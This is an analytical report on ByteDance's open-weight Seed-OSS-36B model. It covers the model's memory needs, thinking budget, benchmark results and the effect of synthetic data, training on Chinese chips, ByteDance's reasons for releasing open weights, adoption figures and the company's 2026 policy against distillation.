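Text in the context window needs memory too. In each of its 64 layers, the model stores lists of numbers called keys and values for every token it has read, and uses them to process later tokens. Each layer has 80 attention heads, which look up information in parallel, but groups of ten heads share one set of keys and values. ByteDance reports 8 sets per layer, with 128 numbers per key and per value for each token. At two bytes per number, one token needs 2 × 64 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 262,144 bytes.

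For the full context of 512,000 tokens, this comes to about 134 GB, nearly twice the size of the weights. Without the sharing, it would be ten times as much. On the 24 GB card, the 6 GB left over would hold at most about 23,000 tokens, so most people who run Seed-OSS at home won't use the long context that ByteDance advertises.

ByteDance's published long-context score for Seed-OSS also covers only 128,000 tokens, a quarter of the model's window. Seed-OSS scored 94.6 at that length on RULER, which tests whether a model can find and combine information in long texts.

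### The thinking budget

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, which makes answers slower and more expensive. Seed-OSS lets the user set a token limit on this thinking when asking a question. During its reasoning, the model periodically writes how much of the limit it has used.

In ByteDance's example, the budget is 512 tokens and the question is about logarithms. After some reasoning, the model generates a note that it has used 129 tokens and has 383 left. Later notes give the remainder as 254 and then 119. When the budget runs out, the model generates a note to that effect and begins its answer.

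ByteDance recommends thinking budgets in multiples of 512, such as 1,024 or 4,096, because it trained the model extensively on those values. A budget of 0 produces a direct answer, and ByteDance advises using 0 instead of any value below 512. If no budget is set, the model's thinking has no length limit.

The model generates the running count itself, as part of the text it has learned to write, so the count is an estimate and could be wrong. ByteDance did not publish figures on how closely the model keeps to its budget, so a developer who needs a strict limit should also cap the length of the whole output, as ByteDance does in its sample code.

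In the published curves, scores on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, and AIME, a mathematics competition, rose with the thinking budget. On IFEval, which checks whether a model follows simple instructions such as a word limit, the model's reasoning was short and its score fluctuated with no clear trend. A larger budget therefore makes sense for a difficult proof or program, but probably not for rewriting an email.

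### What the two base models show

The second base model was pretrained without synthetic instruction data. Researchers can use it to study later training, or compare it with the first base model to see how such data affects benchmark scores.

| Test | With synthetic data | Without |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 81.7 | 61.3 |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 80.6 | 74.6 |
| MMLU-Pro (difficult exam questions) | 65.1 | 60.4 |
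| MMLU (general exam questions) | 84.9 | 84.8 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 5.8 | 7.4 |
| GPQA-D (graduate-level science) | 31.7 | 35.2 |

The synthetic data greatly improves Seed-OSS's MATH score but barely changes its general knowledge. Seed-OSS trained with this data scores higher on MATH than the base model of ByteDance's flagship Seed1.6, which scored 72.9, but the version trained without it trails by more than 11 points. The flagship is ahead on nearly everything else, so the synthetic data most likely contained many worked problems like those in MATH. Such data may be useful for training, but it makes MATH a poor guide to a base model's general ability.

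The version without synthetic data did better on GPQA-D, although 3.5 points there is only about seven questions and could be chance.

Developers add this kind of data largely to make their base models look better on leaderboards, according to the Chinese commentator Liu Cong in 勇哥AI笔记 (2026), *字节开源Seed-OSS模型,36B的理想尺寸,但中文好像不行*. Liu praised ByteDance for being open about the practice, but regretted that the company had optimised the model for English and had not tested it rigorously in other languages, including Chinese.

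### ByteDance's scores and outside tests

ByteDance compared the instruct model with open models of similar size and with its own closed Seed1.6-Thinking. It tested most of the competitors itself. The figures in brackets are the ones their developers reported.

| Test | Seed-OSS-36B | OpenAI gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Seed1.6-Thinking (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 84.7 | 90.3 (91.7) | 81.3 (85) | 86.0 |
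| LiveCodeBench v6 | 67.4 | 63.8 | 60.3 (66) | 66.8 |
| GPQA-D | 71.4 | 72.2 (71.5) | 71.4 (73.4) | 80.7 |
| SimpleQA | 9.7 | 6.7 | 23.6 | 23.7 |
| TAU1-Retail (customer service with tools) | 70.4 | (54.8) | 58.7 (67.8) | 63.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified, planning its own work | 56.0 | (60.7) | 31.0 | 41.8 |

Seed-OSS performed best at tool use and coding, but it knew few obscure facts. Its lead over Qwen depends heavily on whose figures are used. Using Alibaba's own figures for Qwen shrinks the lead on TAU1-Retail from 11.7 points to 2.6 and eliminates it on AIME. Differences in prompts and settings can easily cause gaps of this size, so neither company was necessarily dishonest.

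*OpenCompass* (2026), a paper about an evaluation platform of the same name, supports ByteDance's scores for Seed-OSS. It includes results on six of the tests that ByteDance used, all within about 2 points of ByteDance's own. Seed-OSS averaged 66.45, compared with 66.42 for gpt-oss-20b and 66.00 for a June 2025 version of the closed Seed1.6-Thinking. The closed model did better on the three tests that depend most on knowledge, while Seed-OSS did better on mathematics, programming and following instructions. OpenAI's larger gpt-oss-120b averaged 73.16.

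By late 2026 Seed-OSS was an old model. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, in *Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct* (2026), estimates its score on an index combining many tests at 12, against a median of 8 for open models with between 4 and 40 billion parameters. Many of those models are far smaller than Seed-OSS, so the median is not a demanding standard. In April the model had scored 25.2 on the firm's index, according to a copy of the data at Dataconomy (2026). The weights had not changed, and the median fell as well, so the drop must come from changes to the index.

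Seed-OSS is also slow. It produced 39 tokens per second on the one paid service that Artificial Analysis tracks, less than half the median of 81. Artificial Analysis also found that users waited about 39 seconds for the first word of an answer, including thinking time, compared with a median of 6 seconds. The model is probably slow in large part because it uses every parameter for every token.

Some models of about the same size are clearly better than Seed-OSS for programming. LLMBase's *Model Comparison* gives Alibaba's newer Qwen3.6-35B-A3B a coding index of 41.9. The April figure for Seed-OSS was 16.7, and it completed only 6.8% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench Hard, where a model works through a command line. The coding figures come from different months and may not be strictly comparable, but that is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. LLMBase rates Seed-OSS higher for reasoning, but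 that rating combines whichever test results are available, so it may not be based on the same tests for both models.

### The disclosure about Chinese chips

On 3 December 2026, at a ByteDance scholarship ceremony, the Seed manager Zhu Wenjia said that ByteDance had pretrained Seed-OSS on Chinese-made chips. *字节Seed首次分享大模型技术思考和路线* (邓 and 张, 2026) reported the remark the same day. *字节Seed：未来国产算力可能会为大规模训练提供关键支撑* (2026), a Shanghai Securities News article republished by the financial site 东方财富网, quotes Zhu directly. Zhu added that the work had given ByteDance a lot of experience that would help it train larger models on the next generation of Chinese chips.

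Pretraining Seed-OSS required substantial computing power. A common rule of thumb is that pretraining takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. For 36 billion parameters and 12 trillion tokens, that is roughly 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations. If, for illustration, each chip sustained 120 trillion operations per second, the job would take 10,000 chips about 25 days, or 1,000 chips about 250 days.

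Zhu did not say who made the chips, how many ByteDance used or how efficiently they ran. Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether the chips were a practical alternative to NVIDIA's or whether ByteDance accepted a slow and expensive run to learn from it. The reporting does not support the obvious guess that they were Huawei's Ascend chips. 吕 (2026), in *字节跳动回应国产芯片采用进度*, names Ascend in connection with DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, and gives no maker for the chips behind Seed-OSS. Zhu's statement also covers only pretraining, so ByteDance may have done the later training on other hardware.

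The only evidence for the claim is the company's own statement. ByteDance did not mention the chips when it announced the model in August 2025. A technical report would normally have described the hardware. ByteDance had promised one, according to the European Open Source AI Index, but has not published it.

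## Why ByteDance opened these models, and who used them

ByteDance has said little about why it published these models, and most of the reasons it has given concern research. Deng and colleagues released BAGEL's weights and code hoping to help others who study models that combine text and images. Zhang, Su and colleagues called Seed-Coder an "initial step" towards contributing to open models. ByteDance described Seed-OSS as research-friendly because the release included a version of the base model trained without synthetic data.

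ByteDance gave a more practical reason for a smaller release in April 2025, when ByteDance Seed published the software behind Multi-SWE-RL, a collection of programming problems for training coding agents, and encouraged outsiders to contribute more problems. ByteDance could then train its own coding models on whatever they contributed.

ByteDance said it wanted to help researchers, but a company with purely commercial motives could say the same. The claim is most believable for Seed-OSS, since ByteDance published a version with worse scores only because researchers might want it. Still, if ByteDance had cared mainly about research, it would probably also have published the technical report it had promised.

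Seed's managers have added almost nothing about why the division publishes model weights. According to 邓 and 张, Zhu Wenjia's December 2026 talk was the first in which a Seed manager laid out the division's technical thinking to outsiders. Their 25-point summary of the talk covers why Seed builds its models in-house, why it concentrates its money on ever larger ones and how it protects long-term research, but it contains no reason for publishing weights. Zhu mentioned Seed-OSS only as an example of training on Chinese chips.

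A change of leadership probably doesn't explain why ByteDance began opening these models, since it released UI-TARS in January 2025. The following month, TechNode's *Former Google DeepMind VP joins ByteDance as Seed team research lead* (2025) reported that Wu Yonghui had taken charge of Seed's foundational research and answered directly to ByteDance's chief executive, Liang Rubo. Wu may have encouraged the later releases, but there is no direct evidence of it.

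### Competition with DeepSeek and Qwen

In the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns, Jiang presented Seed-OSS as a challenge to DeepSeek and to Alibaba's cloud business. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, released on 20 January 2025, had brought the small company worldwide attention. According to ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source*, the rest of the Chinese industry spent 2025 trying to match that impact with open models. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) points out that Baidu released its Ernie 4.5 models openly in June 2025, even though its chief executive had been one of China's most prominent advocates of closed models.

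This explanation fits Seed-OSS, which came out seven months after R1, but not UI-TARS, which came out in the same month as R1 and must have been in development well before then. Seed-OSS was also rather small for a serious challenge. Jiang noted that other Chinese companies had released open models dozens of times larger.

There is good evidence that Chinese developers in general faced competitive pressure, but none of these writers reports how ByteDance made its decision. Competition probably made it easier for ByteDance to approve a free general-purpose language model, but it probably wasn't why the company published anything in the first place.

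### An open model beside a closed flagship

Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026) instead describes ByteDance as an "AI application factory" that publishes selected components and competes through its products. The Doubao app passed 100 million daily users in December 2025. Few of those users would install a model themselves, so ByteDance loses little by giving one away. AI Proem's *ByteDance's AI Legacy and Strategy* similarly calls ByteDance's approach hybrid, quiet and product-led.

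OpenAI also offered free models, gpt-oss, alongside its closed GPT models. It released gpt-oss on 5 August 2025, fifteen days before Seed-OSS. ByteDance can't have trained a 36-billion-parameter model from scratch in that time, so it didn't build Seed-OSS in response to gpt-oss, though it might have chosen the name for that reason.

ByteDance held back its Doubao flagships and the stronger UI-TARS-1.5, which supports the hybrid reading. But Seed-OSS roughly matched the closed Seed1.6-Thinking in OpenCompass's tests, so it was not simply an inferior model. ByteDance's advantage over someone who downloaded Seed-OSS came at least as much from its apps and their users as from the quality of its closed model.

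Some of the open releases also look like by-products of work ByteDance needed for itself. It used Seed-Coder's data pipeline for its flagships, and it gained practice in training on Chinese chips through Seed-OSS. Once a company has paid for a model, publishing the weights costs little more. This is an inference from what ByteDance did, but it would explain why the 2025 releases are so varied and don't form a product line.

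### Customers, foreign users and recruits

Developers of open models usually hope to earn money indirectly, by leading users to something they sell. Meinhardt and colleagues give the example of Alibaba, whose Qwen3 model Singapore's national AI programme chose as the basis for its main language model. That choice may bring Alibaba's cloud business customers from across Southeast Asia.

Volcano Engine could gain in a similar way by selling model access to people who install Coze Studio. This is an inference from Alibaba's case, because Meinhardt and colleagues do not examine ByteDance's strategy. The connection to sales is also loose, since Coze Studio works with competitors' models and NVIDIA offers Seed-OSS on its own cloud. If ByteDance were intent on steering developers to Volcano Engine, it could have made both much harder.

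Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, used Hugging Face data to model how developers decide how open to make their models and how other companies then choose which model to build on. They estimated that the short-term benefits of openness covered less than half its costs, and concluded that longer-term aims must play a central part. They inferred this because the model assumes that developers act in their own interest, so long-term benefits have to account for any costs that short-term benefits don't cover. The model can't identify the long-term aim, and its estimates are not specific to ByteDance.

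The evidence that ByteDance wanted users outside China is firmer. AI小小将 (2025) reported in *超过Qwen,字节首次开源大模型Seed-OSS* that ByteDance had optimised Seed-OSS mainly for international use, which fits Liu Cong's complaint that it had neglected Chinese. ByteDance's purpose is less certain, but it may have been to reach foreign companies that want to run a model on their own servers without sending ByteDance any data. That matters for a business whose ownership of TikTok has caused years of political trouble in the United States. ChinaTalk argues more generally that small open models help Chinese developers enter foreign markets, though they can't pay for the largest data centres. If ByteDance was targeting foreign developers, it did little to keep them, since a company that adopted Seed-OSS in 2025 now has an outdated model and no obvious upgrade.

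Researchers themselves may want their work published. Meinhardt and colleagues write that open releases help them gain credibility in the global AI community, and that reputation can help an employer recruit. ByteDance has advertised jobs alongside an open project at least once. In slides for a 2026 conference, its engineer Youjie Li listed veRL, an open framework for training models, among Seed's other infrastructure, next to the words "We (Seed-Infra) are Hiring!" This is weak evidence about the 2025 models, because the slides advertised infrastructure jobs and companies routinely recruit at conferences.

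Publishing did not stop people from leaving Seed. In April 2026, the Chinese news site DoNews carried a report that more than 70 people had left within about a year, 30 of them for AI infrastructure jobs at Tencent. Open work may even have contributed to the departures, since competitors could use it to identify people to hire.

### How widely people used the models

In February 2026, Hugging Face described ByteDance's open-source presence as "relatively low-profile". It listed UI-TARS-1.5, Seed-Coder and the SuperGPQA test questions as the Seed division's notable contributions, but omitted Seed-OSS, which had attracted the headlines about DeepSeek and Alibaba.

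The leading open models have a much larger following than ByteDance's. By mid-2025, developers had built more than 113,000 models on Hugging Face from Alibaba's Qwen, compared with 27,000 from Llama and 6,000 from DeepSeek. UI-TARS and BAGEL are also derived from Qwen, so part of ByteDance's contribution to open AI extends Alibaba's work.

Meinhardt and colleagues count ByteDance among the established companies that publish open models, but the four Chinese model families they profile come from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. Their December 2025 list of the 25 highest-ranked open models on Chatbot Arena, where users compare and rate answers, includes none from ByteDance. Seed-OSS had been out for less than four months at that point. A model can be missing from such a ranking because nobody entered it, so ByteDance's absence is better evidence of low visibility than of low quality.

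Some of ByteDance's smaller releases have had very little use. ByteDance Seed's Hugging Face page shows between 54 and 82 downloads for each of its Artificial Hippocampus Networks, a series of memory add-ons for long texts. These are research prototypes, so their download counts don't indicate the demand for UI-TARS or Seed-OSS. ByteDance built them for Qwen2.5 rather than for one of its own models. Qwen2.5 comes in sizes of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, which take much less computing power to experiment with than the 36 billion of Seed-OSS.

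Download counts are a poor measure of use. In October 2025 the administrators of Unity, a university computing cluster, put a copy of ByteDance's models in a shared folder, and everyone on the cluster can use that copy without adding to the count. People who use a model through a paid cloud service aren't counted either. But an automated test that downloads a model every night adds about 30 downloads a month, even if nobody reads its output.

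Counting derivatives avoids some of these problems, because someone has to modify a model and upload the result. But it misses everything that companies build privately, and the totals vary by source. Hugging Face counted almost as many derivatives of Alibaba's models as of Google's and Meta's combined. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose data Meinhardt and colleagues reproduce, counted more for Alibaba than for Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI combined. Alibaba is far ahead in both counts, and no plausible counting error would put ByteDance near it.

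ByteDance has had more influence through its code and research papers. Its papers are among the most popular on Hugging Face. Zhu called veRL one of the mainstream open frameworks for reinforcement learning with large models. He also said that Hyper-Connections, a Seed design from late 2024 for passing information between a network's layers, had led to a related method at DeepSeek. Zhu has an interest in saying so, but a rival's use of an idea is stronger evidence of its value than a download.

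### How far ByteDance's strategy changed

ByteDance had already opened some of its work before 2025, publishing veRL in 2024. In 2025 it released, for the first time, language models that people could use in place of a paid service, culminating in Seed-OSS.

Later open releases included Ouro, a pretrained model that researchers at Seed Edge, the division's unit for long-term research, released in October 2025. A normal language model passes each token through its layers once, but Ouro passes it through the same group of layers several times, so it can do more computation without more parameters. 邓 and 张 mention later reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses a similar architecture. Those reports made the approach more prominent, although a similarity is not evidence that OpenAI took the idea from Ouro.

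ByteDance kept its next flagships closed. It released Seed 2.1 on 23 June 2026 through Doubao, its coding product TRAE and Volcano Engine's paid interface, according to 第一财经's *字节跳动正式发布Seed2.1* (2026). Its predecessor, Seed 2.0, was also closed. Most of the 2026 launches featured on ByteDance Seed's site are tools for making images, video and sound. ByteDance does not appear to have released a successor to Seed-OSS. According to 杨's *消息称张一鸣反对通过蒸馏手段来提升字节 AI 模型能力* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Information, ByteDance was by August 2026 the only major Chinese AI company whose language models were almost all proprietary.

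ByteDance stopped releasing UI-TARS weights without announcing it. The first version was built on Alibaba's public weights, so ByteDance gave away only what it had added. UI-TARS-2 is built on Seed1.6, a closed flagship model, so publishing its weights would have meant publishing a modified version of that flagship. ByteDance has not said that this is why it withheld them, but the same problem will arise with anything else it builds on its closed models.

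### The decision not to learn from rivals

In July 2026 ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told a meeting of Seed staff that the company would not use distillation to catch up with its competitors, according to two employees cited by The Information. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. In The Standard's *ByteDance founder tells staff to avoid AI distillation The Paper reports*, sources for the Chinese newspaper The Paper describe Zhang as calling for "long-termism and delayed gratification" instead of short-term leaderboard rankings.

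Seed was behind competitors at the time. 高 (2026), in *赌注十万亿*, noted that Seed 2.1 Pro ranked 21st on Artificial Analysis's list of language models. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the much smaller company Moonshot AI, ranked second.

Zhu publicly confirmed the decision in December and gave two main reasons, which Yicai Global's *ByteDance Trains AI Models on Chinese Chips, Shuns Shortcuts* reports in English. First, future models may do more of their reasoning in internal numbers instead of readable text, which would leave less for others to copy. Second, distilled data hides mistakes. If a team adds trillions of tokens of another model's output late in training, its model improves quickly, but the team can no longer tell whether its pretraining was any good.

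The scope of the ban is less clear. TechNode's *Zhang Yiming Says ByteDance’s Seed Team Won’t Rely on AI Distillation* (2026) cautioned that nobody had reported a companywide ban on every form of distillation. Pekingnology's *ByteDance’s Ban on Distilling Rival AI Models unrelated to U.S. regulatory concern* summarises a more detailed account by the journalist Luo Yihang, which relies on unnamed people familiar with the discussions. In that account, researchers proposed a compromise after the release of Kimi K3 in which Seed would learn only from open-weight models, which it could run on its own servers without breaking another company's terms of service. Zhang refused, and Seed then banned its researchers from using competitors' open models as teachers, but still let them use ByteDance's own.

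Luo and The Information also disagree about the motive. People close to ByteDance told The Information that the company's history with the US government over TikTok was one reason. Luo's sources gave TikTok "almost zero" weight and traced the policy to 2023, when ByteDance barred GPT output from its training data. A 2023 origin makes it unlikely that the recent dispute between Washington and Chinese developers created the policy, but the dispute could still have given Zhang another reason to keep it.

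ByteDance can refuse to learn from other companies' models and still publish its own, but the refusal affects what it can release. ByteDance distilled a rival's open-weight model when it used DeepSeek-R1's solutions to train the reasoning version of Seed-Coder. If Luo's account is right, Seed could not build that version the same way today. Seed-Coder also makes it hard to believe that ByteDance had opposed all distillation since 2023. 高 quotes an unnamed executive at a large Chinese technology company who said that ByteDance distilled at first and that Zhang later changed course.

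### Other Chinese developers in 2026

Like ByteDance, other Chinese developers kept their best models closed. In spring 2026 Alibaba offered Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.5-Omni only as hosted services, and Z.ai announced a closed GLM-5-Turbo. ChinaTalk's explanation is that Chinese developers have much less capital than their American competitors and so need paying customers. Investors from the Gulf states, for example, had put about $100 million into MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai), compared with about $15 billion into Anthropic and OpenAI.

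This explains less about ByteDance. 邓 and 张 cite a Bloomberg report from May that ByteDance's managers were considering capital spending of $70 billion in 2026. The company could afford to give models away, but it has less to gain from doing so. ChinaTalk observes that a developer behind the frontier attracts attention more easily with an open model than with a closed one that nobody wants to buy, but ByteDance can put even a middling model in front of Doubao's users.

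The wider turn was also far from complete. One reader of the ChinaTalk article called it the "first blip" in a transition to a mixture of open and closed models that would take years. Moonshot published Kimi K3 a few months later, which supports that view. The success of Chinese rivals' open models put ByteDance under pressure in 2026, but employees described an argument inside Seed about whether to train on the output of stronger models, not about whether to release more of Seed's own.
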